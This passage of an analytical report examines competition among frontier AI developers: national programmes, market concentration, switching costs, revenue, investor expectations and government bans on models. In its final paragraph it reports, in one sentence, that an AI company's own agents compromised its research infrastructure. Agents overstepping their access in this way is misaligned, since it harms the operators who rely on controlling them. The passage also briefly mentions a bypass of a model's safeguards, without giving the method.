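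Anthropic has a commercial interest in tighter controls, which would hold back companies that undercut its prices, and it has accused three of those companies of copying Claude. But much of its evidence has independent support. Chinese executives have also complained about the chip shortage, and Epoch reaches similar conclusions about computing power.

Anthropic's estimate of a 12-to-24-month lead is weaker, because the company doesn't show how it arrived at the range. If Chinese developers were seven months behind in mid-2026, a 12-month lag two years later would mean that they had covered 19 months of American progress in 24 months. That looks possible, given how little the best Chinese scores moved in late 2025. For the lag to reach 24 months, Chinese developers would have to cover only seven months of American progress in the same period, which means slowing to less than a third of the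 American pace.

China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) makes the opposite case. The state-owned newspaper, citing the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence, reported in October that the gap had fallen from 15% earlier in the year to about 3%. Zhang Yaqin, who heads an AI institute at Tsinghua University, estimated the gap at two to three months, or about one generation of models. State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* also estimated that a Chinese model was roughly one release away from the top of a major leaderboard, though no Chinese model had taken and held first place.

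A 3% gap in scores can be larger than it sounds. Kimi K3 trails Fable 5 by five points on the ECI, which is also about 3% of Fable 5's score but amounts to four months of progress. The ECI's zero point is arbitrary, so a percentage of the score doesn't measure anything useful. Lags in months are easier to interpret, and Zhang's figure of two to three months is shorter than any figure in the table above except the one from Artificial Analysis's old index.

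China Daily also cited that index as evidence that Chinese models were close to the frontier. Two months later, none of them was in the index's top ten. Chinese developers have nearly closed the gap several times, and the next strong release may do it again, but they haven't shown that they can pass the leader.

### Europe, the Gulf and South Korea

No other state programme has produced a model as close to the frontier as China's best. The announcements in this table date from 2024 to early 2026.

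| Place | Money | Computing power | Leading model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| European Union | €20 billion sought for gigafactories, within a €200 billion plan that is mostly private money | JUPITER, a German supercomputer with about 24,000 Nvidia chips, open since September 2025 | Mistral Medium 3.5 |
| United Kingdom | Up to £500 million for the Sovereign AI fund | Isambard-AI, with about 5,400 Nvidia chips, open since July 2025 | None near the frontier |
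| United Arab Emirates | MGX, a state-backed fund with a target of about $100 billion | First 200 megawatts of a planned 5-gigawatt campus due in 2026 | K2 Think |
| South Korea | About 10 trillion won ($7 billion) for AI in the 2026 budget | About 13,000 Nvidia chips bought by the government in 2025, out of 260,000 planned for the country | K-EXAONE |

Huxiu cites an estimate that a leading American developer has the equivalent of 1.8 million Nvidia B300 chips, more than 36 times as much as DeepSeek. South Korea's first 13,000 chips are less than 1% of the American developer's total. All 260,000 would be about 14%, and the government plans to divide them among several companies and its own projects.

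Mistral is Europe's best hope, and its record shows how hard it is to keep up. It had already been slipping on the ECI for some time when it released Mistral Medium 3 in May 2025, twelve points behind the leader, a lag of roughly eight months. By April 2026 the lag had doubled to about sixteen months. During this period Mistral raised €1.7 billion in one funding round, mostly from ASML, and began building its own data centre near Paris, but it kept falling behind because the leaders were raising far more.

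Mistral can still do well as a supplier to European governments and companies that don't want to depend on American models. Selling to them doesn't require the best model, so a policy of buying European might secure Mistral's business while giving it less reason to compete at the frontier. Scaling01 thinks Europe has the money and the talent but hasn't shown any real interest in competing.

Britain has taken a different approach by backing Ineffable Intelligence, which is looking for a new method. A small state can't outspend OpenAI, so funding an unusual idea makes more sense than paying for a weaker copy of GPT. But the Sovereign AI fund's entire budget, about $670 million, is less than Ineffable raised in its first round and equals about six days of Anthropic's spending. If Ineffable succeeds, Britain will also share the proceeds with Google, an incumbent.

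The Gulf states have more cash than any of these, and cheap energy. So far they have mainly supported the American leaders. MGX has invested in OpenAI and xAI, and OpenAI is to use the first gigawatt of the Abu Dhabi campus. The Emirates' own K2 Think, released in September 2025, was built on one of Alibaba's Qwen models, though the university behind it has since trained its own base model. The chips are American, so Washington can decide how many the Emirates get and who may use them.

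South Korea has the most systematic programme. In August 2025 the government chose five teams to build national models and planned to drop the weakest every six months. LG's K-EXAONE came first in the opening round in January 2026. It scored 32 on Artificial Analysis's index, where the leading model scored about 50. The official target is 95% of the performance of the world's best models, so a team that just met it would still be behind them.

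### What could arrive in time

Lifland and colleagues expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, notes that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation of AI research by 2028, while a simple forecast by METR has AI doing more than 99% of that research by 2032.

If the milestone arrives in 2027 or 2028, only the fastest kinds of support can make a difference. A government could give money to an existing developer, buy it chips if the United States allows the sale, or steal a model for it. Europe's gigafactories would be opening at about the time the leaders finished automating their research, and each would have as many chips as xAI installed in 2024. Epoch also expects the gap to narrow little for two or three years, which means until at least April 2028.

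A state that started now could have large data centres and the power to run them by 2032. That would remove one obstacle for the Gulf and perhaps for Europe, but both would still need research teams as good as the incumbents'. China already has such teams, and on optimistic assumptions its chip industry could reach a competitive scale in the early 2030s, around when Forethought's odds of an American win begin to fall. State backing is therefore a realistic way to take the lead if timelines are long, and China is by far the most likely state to take it this way.

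### A government in a hurry

These schedules assume that governments keep acting much as they do now. A government convinced that superintelligence was two years away might seize companies, merge them or fund a project regardless of cost. The United States founded the Manhattan Project in August 1942 and carried out the first nuclear test just under three years later. A project that started in January 2027 and moved as fast would finish around the end of 2029, after the dates in the 2027 and 2028 forecasts but before METR's 2032.

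In the United States such a project would almost certainly help the incumbents. The Manhattan Project hired DuPont to make plutonium rather than founding a new chemical company. A government in a hurry would go to the developers with the best models, and might take chips from the others to supply them, as officials plan to do in *AI 2027*. This would threaten Meta and SpaceXAI more than Anthropic or OpenAI, although the incumbents' shareholders might dislike it too.

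Governments can also take an incumbent's best model off the market, as the United States temporarily did with Fable 5, but another incumbent is usually best placed to benefit.

China is where a merger could help an entrant substantially. Anthropic cites a study estimating that, with tighter export controls, the United States would have about 11 times as much AI computing power as China. If the largest developer in each country had a fifth of the national total, the American one would also have about 11 times as much as the Chinese one. If Beijing instead gave all of China's chips to a single developer, that gap would shrink to about 2.2 times, which is small enough for distillation to make up most of it.

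The advantage would disappear if Washington did the same, because merging everything on both sides brings the ratio back to eleven. A Chinese merger would help most if it happened early and quietly, or if American politics and antitrust law prevented a response. China would also give up the variety that Gul considers its strength, and rival teams would lose months learning to work together. Stealing American weights could save more time than merging, but China would still have fewer chips to run them on.

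Europe and South Korea have little to merge, but they could bargain with supplies needed to make AI chips. The Dutch company ASML makes machines needed to produce advanced chips, and two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the specialised memory in AI chips. Governments that expected to be shut out could threaten to withhold these supplies unless they got access to the best models. Withholding them would slow the incumbents' next data centres but not affect the chips they already have, so it would do much more to delay a milestone otherwise due in 2032 than one due in 2027. The threat would also be more likely to win a share of an incumbent's technology than to create a new leader.

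A government might use its control to slow its own companies down. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support international tools for pacing automated AI development. IFP proposes moving people and chips away from the riskiest research once it crosses set thresholds, and wants stronger chip controls partly so that the United States has a large enough lead to do this. If the United States paused for six months while China carried on at full speed, a seven-month lead over Chinese developers would shrink to one month, and an 18-month lead would shrink to a year.

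## Does a lead in capability secure the market?

A better model helps a company win customers but doesn't guarantee that they will stay. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue during the first seven months of 2026, although OpenAI held first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index until June. Few other companies could have taken those customers, because selling a frontier model requires so much computing power. The leading companies seem fairly secure as a group, but any single one seems much less secure.

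### Fixed costs and complementary assets

A developer pays for research and training once, however many people use the model. If a model costs $5 billion to develop, a company with $50 billion of sales spends a tenth of its revenue on it, while one with $5 billion spends all of its revenue. The larger company can charge less or put more into its next model. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) describes the resulting loop, in which better AI brings in revenue, which pays for more computing power, which makes better AI.

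This advantage of scale is weaker than in ordinary software, which costs almost nothing to copy. Every answer from a model uses chips and electricity, so costs rise with sales.

In *Old Moats for New Models*, a 2024 chapter for the National Bureau of Economic Research, Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj make the most systematic case for a concentrated market. They use David Teece's framework, which also explains how EMI lost the CT scanner market. The framework focuses on whether an inventor can stop others from using the idea and who controls the complementary assets, Teece's term for the other things needed to sell it.

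On the first question, they think ideas will leak to competitors. Patents do little to protect language models, partly because Google published the transformer. Secret weights and know-how help protect a lead for now, but engineers change jobs and take what they know with them.

They still expect a few companies to dominate, because leaders can control six complementary assets: computing power, the capacity to serve models to customers, safety procedures, benchmarks, private training data, and usage data. Newcomers would mostly build applications on top of someone else's model, much as app developers depend on Apple and Google. They cite synthetic insulin as a precedent, since Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk still dominate that market more than two decades after the patents on their formulations expired.

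Part of this forecast looks right. By August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning about $105 billion a year, roughly half of an estimated $200 billion market for generative AI. But Anthropic reached the top by renting computers from Amazon and Google, which also invested in it. Owners of complementary assets can evidently profit by backing a newcomer as well as by shutting it out.

In *Who Will Make Money on AI?*, a paper for the Center for a New American Security, Gertz and Kilcrease (2026) also find concentration in both infrastructure and models. They warn that it could increase through circular financing, in which a supplier invests in a developer that spends the money on the supplier's products. A newcomer without such backing has to pay for its chips some other way.

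Learning from use is the least proven of the six. In principle, a developer with more customers sees more of its model's mistakes, and fixing them attracts more customers. Narayanan and Kapur write in *Up the Stack* that businesses have so far been reluctant to let developers train on their private data, but that one willing customer in each industry might be enough to start the cycle.

Azoulay and colleagues saw one good hope for competition, which was a "rogue" technology giant that gave models away to weaken its rivals. They had Meta in mind. Amazon may now have a similar motive, because it can sell computing power regardless of which model its customers run. It released its first open model, Ergo, in December 2026. But Amazon owns part of Anthropic, so it has less reason than Meta did to make frontier models cheap.

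### If models are interchangeable

Narayanan and Kapur expect little lasting profit from selling access to models. Their argument rests on the Bertrand paradox, a result in economics about companies that sell identical products. If two companies can each supply a million tokens at a cost of $10 and both charge $40, either can win every customer by charging $39. The other responds with $38, and the price keeps falling to $10, which leaves nothing to pay for training.

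A better model or a cost of switching lets the leader charge more:

highest price = rival's cost + value of the better model + customer's cost of switching

Suppose a rival charges $10 per million tokens. If the leader's answers are worth an extra $6 per million tokens and switching would cost a customer the equivalent of $4, the leader can charge up to $20. If the rival's model catches up, the limit falls to $14, and if switching also becomes free, it falls to $10.

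Narayanan and Kapur think the AI industry is close to that last case. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make similar models, hundreds of benchmarks show customers how similar they are, and routing tools let a business change supplier easily. Selling more wouldn't make up for low margins. At a 5% profit margin, the industry would need $16–32 trillion of revenue a year to recover the $4–8 trillion that investors may put into AI infrastructure over five years. The upper figure is about a quarter of the world economy.

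They also looked at six earlier industries with expensive infrastructure, including railways, airlines and telecoms. In most of them, the companies that built the infrastructure earned much less than the businesses that used it. One of their colleagues, Mihir Kshirsagar, blames regulation for the poor returns in railways, electricity and telecoms. If he is right, those cases are weaker evidence about AI, which governments regulate much more lightly. Cloud providers escaped the pattern by making it hard for customers to leave, and the chipmaker TSMC escaped it by becoming close to a monopoly.

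AI companies are trying to move "up the stack", as the cloud companies did. They are going from selling tokens to selling products that customers build into their work. A business that uses an AI agent for a year accumulates stored memory, connected documents and staff who know how to use it, and has to rebuild much of that if it switches to another provider. In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Tag, which works more like a colleague than a tool. Replacing such an agent could mean losing knowledge that nobody wrote down.

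Demand for such products was already strong. Menlo Ventures (2025), an investor in Anthropic, found that applications made up more than half of business spending on AI in 2025. But OpenAI and Anthropic have to compete for that spending with Microsoft and Google, which can add AI to software that businesses already buy.

Switching costs also reduce the value of a short lead in capability. Suppose moving to another supplier would cost a business $100,000, and a better model would save it $50,000 a month. If the business expects the better model to stay ahead for seven weeks, the median lead on the ECI since GPT-4, it would save about $80,000 and should stay with its current supplier. If it expects a lead of five and a half months, it would save $275,000 and should move. Frequent changes in first place can therefore protect the company with the most customers, because no rival stays ahead long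 enough to make moving worthwhile.

The commodity argument also depends on timelines. Narayanan and Kapur describe a mature industry in which new training runs no longer bring large improvements, and they think runaway self-improvement is highly implausible. If AI research is automated in 2027, the leaders' models could become very different from everyone else's before the industry matures. On a long timeline, price competition and switching costs have much more time to matter.

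### Revenue and market shares

The best recent figures put Anthropic clearly ahead of OpenAI in revenue. The first two rows below come from You and Bye, and their combined total for the start of 2026 implies the OpenAI figure for the end of 2025. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue comes from Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, and OpenAI's comes from *OpenAI收入增长停滞 Anthropic展现盈利潜力* (2026), an article on the Chinese finance portal CFi.CN. The November figure comes from a Wall Street Journal report cited by Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*.

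| Period | Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| End of 2025 | Annualised revenue | $9 billion | About $21 billion |
| July–August 2026 | Annualised revenue | $65 billion | Over $40 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | Revenue in the quarter | $16.8 billion | About $10 billion |
| End of November 2026 | Annualised revenue | No comparable figure | About $50 billion |

Annualised revenue is a loose measure, and OpenAI wouldn't tell Forlini how it calculates its own. The quarterly figures are better but not fully comparable, because the two companies account differently for sales made through cloud providers. Adjusting for that difference would have to cut Anthropic's revenue by 40% to close the gap, which seems unlikely.

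Anthropic is also in better financial shape. It made an adjusted operating profit of 11–15% of revenue in the third quarter, depending on the report, while OpenAI lost about $1.09 for every dollar it took in. OpenAI may still have more users. ChatGPT had more than 700 million a week by the summer of 2025, though many of them pay nothing.

Google's AI revenue is too mixed up with its other businesses to add to the table, but surveys of business customers give some idea of its position. Menlo Ventures (2025) put Anthropic at 32% of business use in mid-2025, OpenAI at 25%, Google at 20%, Meta at 9% and DeepSeek at 1%. Economists often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the results. These five shares give 2,131. Under the 2023 American merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

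Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI, surveyed 100 executives at large companies and found a different leader. The Decoder reported that OpenAI received about 56% of their spending on models. The executives expected OpenAI's share to be 53% in 2026, with 18% each for Anthropic and Google.

Each investor's survey ranked first a company that the investor had backed. The surveys also measured different things, since Menlo Ventures counted use and Andreessen Horowitz counted money. The executives nevertheless seem to have badly underestimated Anthropic, whose revenue went from less than half of OpenAI's to about one and a half times OpenAI's in eight months.

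### When customers followed the better model

Anthropic's early growth partly fits the view that the best model wins. Menlo Ventures, quoted in Willison (2024), reported that OpenAI's share of the business market had fallen from 50% to 34% in a year while Anthropic's had doubled from 12% to 24%. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet became the best model available, some businesses switched to it from GPT-4. But businesses that changed models mentioned security (46%) and price (44%) slightly more often than performance (42%).

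Coding agents had a much larger effect. You and Bye think these agents crossed a threshold of usefulness around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. Anthropic's annualised revenue then more than tripled in three months, even though Opus 4.5 scored five points below GPT-5.2 Pro on the ECI. Customers were following capability, but not the kind that a general index measures best.

OpenAI's models held or shared first place on the ECI from the release of GPT-6 Astra through November, yet its annualised revenue at the end of November was about the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's plan. The Journal's sources partly blamed GPT-6.2. One early tester "genuinely hated" parts of it and recommended Claude Opus 5.5 for coding, though he was very impressed by how well GPT-6.2 could operate a computer.

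Two flat months are too few to show a lasting decline, and the figures come from anonymous sources. OpenAI says its annualised revenue from businesses doubled in the third quarter. Anthropic's revenue growth was also slow by its standards that summer, at 45% in three months. Mowshowitz attributes this mostly to Anthropic's models comparing poorly with OpenAI's in practical use. Customers seem to notice which model works better for them, sometimes within a quarter, but the ECI does not reliably identify that model.

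### How belief in short timelines moves money

If many investors back today's leaders because they expect automated AI research soon, the leaders get more money for chips and become harder to catch. The investment then helps to create the market position that investors expected, even if automated research arrives later than they thought.

One argument made in the summer of 2025 was that this process was nearly complete. On this view, the contenders were already set, and no new group of willing investors was left to fund another credible challenger. About $70 billion, more than a third of American venture funding in the first half of that year, had gone to 11 companies. Many investors also seemed to assume that the race to superintelligence would be the last, because the winner would make every later discovery.

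The argument was wrong if taken literally, because six neolabs have raised about $18 billion, but it has held up better as a claim about scale. Anthropic alone had raised $141 billion before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. The stock market did turn out to be a new source of money, but an incumbent was the first to use it. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic's share sale raised another $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion.

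The higher a company's valuation, the smaller the stake it has to sell to raise a given amount. Anthropic raised its $81 billion by selling about 5% of the company. If Safe Superintelligence, which PitchBook valued at $32 billion, tried to raise the same amount at that valuation, the new investors would own 72% of it.

Leading companies therefore gain from persuading investors that automated research is close and that they will get there first. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic says in its share prospectus that "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, is the core of its business plan, and warns that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Such claims may still be true, and American companies can be sued for misleading investors in a prospectus, which gives them some reason to be careful.

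It is hard to tell how much of Anthropic's value depends on investors expecting superintelligence. Fortune (2026) gives its valuation as $183 billion in December 2025, about 20 times its annualised revenue at the end of that year. At the November share price, it was worth about 22 times its annualised third-quarter revenue. The multiple barely changed, so revenue growth can explain nearly all of the eightfold rise in valuation. Investors paying 20 times revenue still expect a great deal of growth, but they could expect that without expecting superintelligence.

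According to Fortune, Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic's revenue might well pass OpenAI's within a year. This happened sooner than he had suggested. His record of forecasting revenue is some evidence that he understands his own business, but much weaker evidence that he can predict when AI research will be automated.

Investors who provide money because of a forecast can withdraw it if the forecast changes. Anthropic has promised to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power, equal to about 12 years of its revenue at the third-quarter rate. OpenAI has promised to buy about $750 billion by the end of 2029, equal to about 15 years of its revenue at the November rate. To meet these commitments, both companies need to keep growing very fast or keep raising money.

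Investors reacted quickly to the report that OpenAI's revenue had stalled. According to Forlini, shares in CoreWeave, which rents out AI computers, fell 12% on 4 December. Nvidia's fell 8%, partly because of a Senate hearing about the company. Anthropic's shares were roughly flat that day, at 45% above their offer price, so investors seem to have worried more about OpenAI's suppliers than about its main rival.

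OpenAI was meanwhile struggling to raise $20 billion, even after cutting both its valuation and the amount it was seeking. But a source told Forlini that it has $130 billion, enough to last almost three years at the $45 billion it expects to use up in 2026. A long slump would probably hurt neolabs sooner, since they have smaller reserves and little revenue. Google would be safest because its advertising business can pay for its AI research.

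### Losing access to a market

A government can remove a leading model from sale much faster than a rival can overtake it. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and its own employees, from using Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company switched both models off for everyone to ensure compliance. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline to comply* (2026), an Associated Press report, confirms the withdrawal.

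Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a way around Fable's safeguards. It replied that the method had found only minor, known software flaws, which other public models could also find. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Anthropic planned to begin restoring access the next day, according to *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Fable 5 was therefore unavailable for about 19 of its first 84 days.

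The interruption did little visible damage to Anthropic's position, since its annualised revenue reached $65 billion by the end of July. Its other models had stayed on sale, and OpenAI couldn't take full advantage because it had limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners at the government's request. A longer ban on one company alone would be much more dangerous, especially if customers could switch easily.

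Anthropic also seems to have lost business because of its own precautions. Even before the order, it kept Fable customers' data for 30 days to study attempts to get around the safeguards, and Mowshowitz lists this among the reasons Anthropic grew more slowly that summer.

Ten days before the June order, President Trump set up a voluntary scheme in which officials can examine advanced models for up to a month before release. A month is more than half of the seven weeks a model typically spends in first place. The ranking stays the same if every company waits equally long, but officials could decide who leads for a while if they clear one company's model in a week and hold another's for a month.

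The European Union has slower but broader powers. Since August 2026, its AI Act has let the European Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The Commission can fine a company that doesn't comply up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a large developer, the maximum fine is about 11 days of revenue, so losing European customers would usually matter more. Those customers would probably turn to another incumbent first, though some might choose Mistral.

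Lawsuits after security incidents have rarely removed a market leader. In 2017 hackers stole data on about 147 million people from Equifax, one of the three main American credit bureaus. Equifax's shares fell by about a third, and two years later the company agreed to pay up to $700 million, but it is still one of the three. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Delta Air Lines sued over losses of about $500 million, but CrowdStrike kept nearly all its customers.

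OpenAI seems to have fared similarly so far. Its revenue grew about 50% between the second and third quarters of 2026, even though its own agents compromised its research infrastructure in July. But Equifax and CrowdStrike both sell services that are hard to replace, whereas a business that only rents a model can move to a competitor in days. A developer that sells mainly tokens therefore risks losing more business after a scandal than one whose agents already run its customers' daily work.
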